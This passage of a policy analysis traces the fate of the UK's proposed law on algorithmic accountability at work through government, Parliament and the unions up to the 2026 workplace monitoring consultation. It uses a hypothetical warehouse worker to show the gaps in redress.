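The draft clauses contain no penalty, no route to an employment tribunal and no right to compensation. This is their most serious gap, because the other texts promise redress. The APPG on the Future of Work wanted each explanation to tell workers what redress was available, but that redress does not yet exist.

If Marta asks for her explanation and the employer ignores her, it is not clear from the draft clauses what she could do. With an Equality Act claim, she could go to a tribunal and ask for compensation. With a data protection claim, she could complain to the Information Commissioner or go to court. English courts sometimes let people sue over a broken statutory duty when the statute provides no remedy, but only if they conclude that Parliament intended to allow it. Marta would have to persuade a court of that before it considered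 her complaint about the 45 minutes.

Suppose the employer does explain, admits that the clock kept running, but refuses to withdraw the warning. The proposed Act might require it to take reasonable steps to correct the system, but the draft clauses give her no way to have the warning cancelled. She could raise a grievance with the same employer. If it later dismissed her, the explanation would be good evidence in an unfair dismissal claim. In 2021, however, a worker usually had three months to bring such a claim. The draft clauses allow the same period for requesting an explanation, so someone who waited too long to ask could run out of time to sue.

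Existing law would put some pressure on employers to explain their systems. McKinley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, under European case law, a lack of transparency might shift the burden of proof to the employer in a discrimination case. An employer that could not explain its system might then lose. But this helps only people with a plausible discrimination claim, and Marta may not have one.

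Adams-Prassl described an American lawsuit that shows why responsibility needs to be clear. Workers at a large warehouse had allegedly lost their jobs because of their union activity. The company argued that the local manager neither understood nor controlled the automated productivity system that had dismissed them. Adams-Prassl called this "a pretty clever defence", since a manager who did not understand the system could hardly have used it to target union members. The proposed Act would make that defence harder to use, because the company would have had to assess the system beforehand and be able to explain it, but it would not settle what the company owed the workers.

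IFOW suggested apportioning compensation as courts do in cases of contributory negligence, where a judge reduces an injured person's damages to reflect their share of the blame. Presumably it meant to divide compensation between organisations, not to hold Marta partly responsible. If a court valued her loss at £5,000 and held the software supplier 60% responsible, the supplier would pay £3,000 and the warehouse £2,000. English law already has rules for sharing liability between several wrongdoers, which would be a closer model. Under either model, Parliament would first have to give Marta a right to compensation.

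## What became of the proposal in government, Parliament and the unions?

The proposed Act's first supporters had contributed to it. The trade union Prospect (2020), which had sat on IFOW's Task Force, welcomed *Mind the Gap* and its call for a new law two days after the report came out. The union's general secretary, Mike Clancy, warned that technology could become a "Trojan horse for old forms of discrimination".

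Prospect highlighted two proposals that would strengthen unions directly. The first would give unions digital access to members and potential members. The second would put union equality representatives on a statutory footing, with their own rights to data. This could have helped a representative in Marta's warehouse spot the pattern of warnings in the heavy-goods aisles.

Employers seem to have said little in public about the proposed Act, perhaps because they never had a bill to oppose.

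### The government's answer

IFOW had good access to government. Logan Graham, who led its research on hiring audits, later became a special adviser on AI at 10 Downing Street, according to IFOW. In September 2021 the government published an AI strategy that listed three approaches to regulation: removing some existing rules, leaving each regulator to deal with its own sector, or adding principles and rules for AI that applied across sectors. IFOW pointed out that it had recommended the last of these in *Mind the Gap*. However, the similarity does not show that IFOW influenced the strategy, and the government had only listed the option.

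In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government adopted five principles for every sector, including fairness, transparency and a way to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them, at first without any new legal duties.

Ministers argued that AI was changing too quickly for detailed legislation, and rigid requirements could hold back innovation and burden businesses. They also thought regulators understood their own sectors best. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, could develop rules for the uses of AI it oversaw, as described in Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee*. This approach suits medicines, where one regulator knows the whole field, better than employment, where safety, personal data and discrimination belong to different regulators. Nor does a principle give any of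 those regulators a power they lack.

IFOW replies in *What we do* that "governance and innovation go together". Its evidence includes the association Thomas described to MPs and peers between consulting workers and getting better results from technology, though this might not be causal. The government was worried about what an assessment would cost an employer, while IFOW was worried about the harm a bad system would do to everyone else. Nobody seems to have estimated either for the proposed Act.

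In 2023 the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked for more than the white paper offered. It said employers should consult workers and get their consent before monitoring them, according to Computer Weekly. It also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to turn its draft guidance on monitoring into a code for the people who design and operate connected technology at work.

Ministers declined to require the algorithmic impact assessments that the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) proposed, but public bodies were willing to fund and publicise a voluntary version. The Information Commissioner's Office helped to pay for the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the government's website describes it. IFOW traces the method back to its research for *Mind the Gap*.

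### The unions' bills

The TUC published a manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, in March 2021, five months after *Mind the Gap*. By the end of that year, the parliamentary group had added the TUC's demand for consultation on "high risk" AI to the proposal, which makes it harder to tell where later bills got their ideas.

The Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced one such bill on 17 May 2023. His speech appears in the official record of debates, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023). Whitley said he had drawn on the TUC manifesto, and he did not mention IFOW. His bill would have required employers to:

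- consult staff and unions before introducing AI
- include an equality audit in every data protection impact assessment, and publish the assessment
- allow human review of high-risk decisions made by AI

It would also have reversed the burden of proof in discrimination claims about AI decisions, requiring employers to show they had not discriminated.

Whitley's bill provided for a narrower assessment than the proposed Act, because an equality audit does not cover job quality, but it offered stronger redress. Workers would have had a right not to be harmed by an employer's processing of inaccurate data about them, and they could have enforced it in an employment tribunal. Marta could have argued that a record counting 45 minutes of conveyor stoppage as working time was inaccurate. IFOW's draft clauses would have entitled her to an explanation of the mistake, but not to bring a claim over it.

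Whitley told MPs he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law". The Commons set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 24 November 2023, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in October.

In April 2024 the TUC published a complete draft bill of its own, written by the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters. Allen had served with Thomas as an independent adviser to the government's review of bias in algorithms. According to the TUC, the project's advisory committee included IFOW, the industry body techUK, Prospect and several other unions, and MPs from different parties.

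IFOW's seat on a large committee gave it a chance to influence the TUC's bill, but does not show that it did. The TUC says the policy in the bill is its own and not necessarily that of the organisations on the committee. The drafters also had four years of TUC research to draw on, including the manifesto and a legal report.

The main duties in the TUC's bill resemble those IFOW proposed. According to the TUC's *UK is losing race against time to regulate AI in the workplace*, employers would have to consult unions about high-risk and intrusive AI and meet a duty of "transparency, observability and explainability". They would also have to carry out a workplace AI risk assessment before using AI for high-risk decisions. The TUC described the bill as "ready to go", but the Conservative government did not take it up, and Labour did not adopt it after winning the election that July.

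### Two attempts in the House of Lords

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tried next, starting with the public sector. His Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill would have required public bodies to assess the impact of such systems and meet transparency standards. It passed the Lords in February 2025 but has not become law. It mainly concerned people affected by official decisions, so it would not have helped Marta or most other employees of private companies.

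The wording of the bill on public authorities is close to IFOW's draft clauses, but this is poor evidence that one came from the other. IFOW seems to have borrowed from Canada's directive on automated decisions, and the bill could easily have drawn on it too, since Canada wrote the directive for government departments.

The connection is much clearer in the three amendments that Clement-Jones proposed to the Employment Rights Bill in June 2025. IFOW says its research shaped them, and its *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) includes the debate. Clement-Jones cited IFOW several times, along with the parliamentary group's report, and recommended the Good Work Charter as a checklist. The amendments were the closest the assessment duty for private employers came to becoming law.

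Amendment 149 would have required an employer to complete a "workplace AI risk and impact assessment" before developing or introducing a system that might significantly affect employment rights or conditions. The employer would have had to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, after any substantial change to the system, and when evidence emerged of significant unforeseen risks. IFOW's draft clauses had allowed two years between reviews.

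The employer would have had to record the system's purpose, how it worked, how the employer would monitor it, and the measurements and methods used. It would also have had to identify the likely risks and its response to them, such as adjusting the system or training staff. Amendment 150 would have required consultation with the people likely to be affected and their representatives.

Judging by the assessment's name, IFOW may not have been the only influence. Clement-Jones said "we" had coined the name, but it is the name of the risk assessment in the TUC's draft bill with one word, "impact", added.

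Amendment 148's definition of an AI system might have excluded some workplace systems. It covered a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. Clement-Jones quoted a looser description from the explanatory note, which covered any engineered system "generating outputs from inputs using algorithmic techniques". Marta's warehouse system, which divides the items she collected by the hours she was clocked in, fits the note's description. But it arguably infers nothing, so her employer could have claimed that it did not need an assessment.

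The amendments were also weak on enforcement. They left disclosure and enforcement to guidance from the Fair Work Agency, the single enforcement body for employment rights that the parliamentary group had expected in 2021. The agency would have had six months to issue the guidance. Guidance cannot create a penalty, so the amendments had much the same gap as IFOW's draft clauses.

| Proposal | Assessment | Transparency | Consultation | Redress and regulator |
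|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Act, 2020–21 | Before use, with a review every two years | Public statement, with a summary and explanation on request | Workers, with a role for unions | Regulators could suspend a system, but the draft clauses give individuals no remedy |
| Whitley's bill, 2023 | Equality audit within the data protection assessment | Employer publishes the assessment | Staff and unions, before AI is introduced | Human review and tribunal claims, with guidance from ministers |
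| TUC draft bill, 2024 | Before high-risk decisions | Duty to be transparent and explain decisions | Unions, on high-risk AI | Protection against unfair dismissal by AI |
| Lords amendments, 2025 | Before use, every 12 months and after major changes | Left to guidance | People affected and their representatives | Left to Fair Work Agency guidance |

Baroness Jones, replying for the government, said that data protection law already placed obligations on employers, and that the Data (Use and Access) Bill contained safeguards for decisions made solely by software. She did not address systems that advise a manager, which the amendments would have covered. A Conservative minister had given Byrne, a Labour MP, much the same answer seven years earlier.

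Jones also said the government had deliberately left AI and monitoring out of the Employment Rights Bill because the technology was new and it wanted to consult on all the options. She said IFOW would be welcome to contribute. The amendments were "probing" ones, which peers use to make a minister explain the government's position, so Clement-Jones probably could not have expected much more than the promise of a consultation.

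Peers returned to the subject on 21 July 2025, at the bill's report stage. Lord Freyberg, an independent peer, supported amendments from Clement-Jones and the Conservative Lord Holmes, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. Holmes wanted employers to follow principles for AI and appoint an officer responsible for it. He also wanted them to get workers' informed consent before AI systems used their data or made decisions about their employment. Consent is a weaker protection than it sounds, because workers who need the job can't easily refuse.

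Freyberg admitted that the government was "highly unlikely" to accept Holmes's amendments, and the Employment Rights Act became law in December 2025 without them or the assessment duty.

### The 2026 consultation

The promised consultation opened on 8 July 2026 and closed on 30 September. In the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), ministers asked whether to regulate "workplace monitoring technologies", meaning digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. They offered three options:

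- **Option A:** a statutory code of practice, with guidance
- **Option B:** a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives
- **Option C:** guidance with no statutory force

The definition includes systems that follow simple rules, so it would cover the system at Marta's warehouse more clearly than IFOW's draft clauses or Amendment 148. But it refers to workers and their activities and does not mention job applicants, so it would probably not cover the supermarket chain's hiring tool.

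None of the options would create the proposed Act's central duty, which would require employers to examine a system's effects on equality and job quality and act on the results. Employers would still have to carry out data protection impact assessments, and a code or guidance could encourage them to check, for instance, whether performance scores put disabled or part-time staff at a disadvantage. The government also did not propose new powers for regulators to suspend systems.

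A code under option A would matter mainly to people who already had a legal claim. Suppose the warehouse dismisses Marta because of her recorded speed, without ever explaining how it measured her time. If a tribunal awarded her £8,000 for unfair dismissal, it could raise the award by up to 25%, to £10,000, if it found that the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. If she had only received a warning, she could not bring a claim just because the employer broke the code.

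Option B would apply earlier, requiring the warehouse to discuss the system with representatives before introducing it. They could mention the conveyor belt then. The warehouse would have to negotiate with a view to agreement, but could go ahead without one. If it skipped the consultation, a tribunal might order it to pay compensation. The government also asked whether employers should have to stop using a system until they had consulted properly. That would bring back some of the suspension power IFOW wanted, but only as a remedy for a failure to consult.

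Ministers gave several arguments against a legal duty. Small firms may lack the staff to run a consultation. It may be unclear when the duty applies, because monitoring tools often arrive gradually, through pilots and software updates. Delays could also discourage employers from adopting useful technology, and the government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The point about gradual change is a good one and also applies to the proposed Act, because somebody would have to decide which updates had changed a system's function enough to require another assessment.

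The UK government also made a case for consultation, but some of its evidence was weak. It cited a finding by the polling company Gallup that business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. Engagement here means roughly how committed people feel to their work, not whether anyone consulted them about the software.

The government also did not know how common monitoring was. It cited a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, but other estimates ranged from 20% to 85%, probably in part because the surveys defined monitoring differently. Atkins and Byrne had also lacked basic facts when they debated the subject in 2018. The government said it might decide not to intervene if the evidence showed no clear problem.

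This was a retreat from what Labour had promised. In its submission of 28 September, *Make Work Pay*, the TUC quoted Labour's commitment that, "at a minimum", proposals to introduce surveillance technology would be subject to consultation and negotiation. That is essentially option B, but the government now said it had no settled preference. The TUC also cited a 2020 Prospect survey of 7,500 members, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology.

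The British Retail Consortium (BRC), the retailers' trade association, set out the three options for its members and asked for their views. It called option B the most burdensome for employers and noted that the threshold for consultation was unclear. It said that guidance alone would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change. According to the BRC's *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, the government had originally planned to present the statutory code as its lead proposal. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), lawyers at Morrison Foerster, asked in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* whether the proposals would bring clarity or just complicate matters for businesses.

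The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal and telecoms workers, strongly supported option B. It wanted employers to consult before making a final decision to buy or use a system, and to hand over their data protection and equality impact assessments. Its submission, described in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), also called for mandatory impact assessments, testing for discrimination and clear routes to redress. These demands together come close to the proposed Act, but the union's summary does not mention IFOW's proposal. The CWU says it raised workplace surveillance in Labour's policy discussions before the 2024 election, so unions had at least some influence on the commitment behind the consultation.

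The unions have continued to campaign on AI at work. The TUC's 2026 Congress unanimously passed a motion on AI and workers' voice, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). In November, TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm, published a report based on a workshop with 20 union representatives and called for workers to have a say before employers introduce AI, according to Shipton's *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (2026).

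IFOW does not appear to have published a response to the consultation, despite Jones's invitation. It still promotes its voluntary assessment and serves as the parliamentary group's secretariat. Its support for the 2025 amendments suggests that it still wants a legal duty.

The government has promised a response but does not seem to have published one yet. On 3 December 2026, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the question as under consideration. Option B would need primary legislation, so even if ministers chose it now, they would have to find time for another bill.
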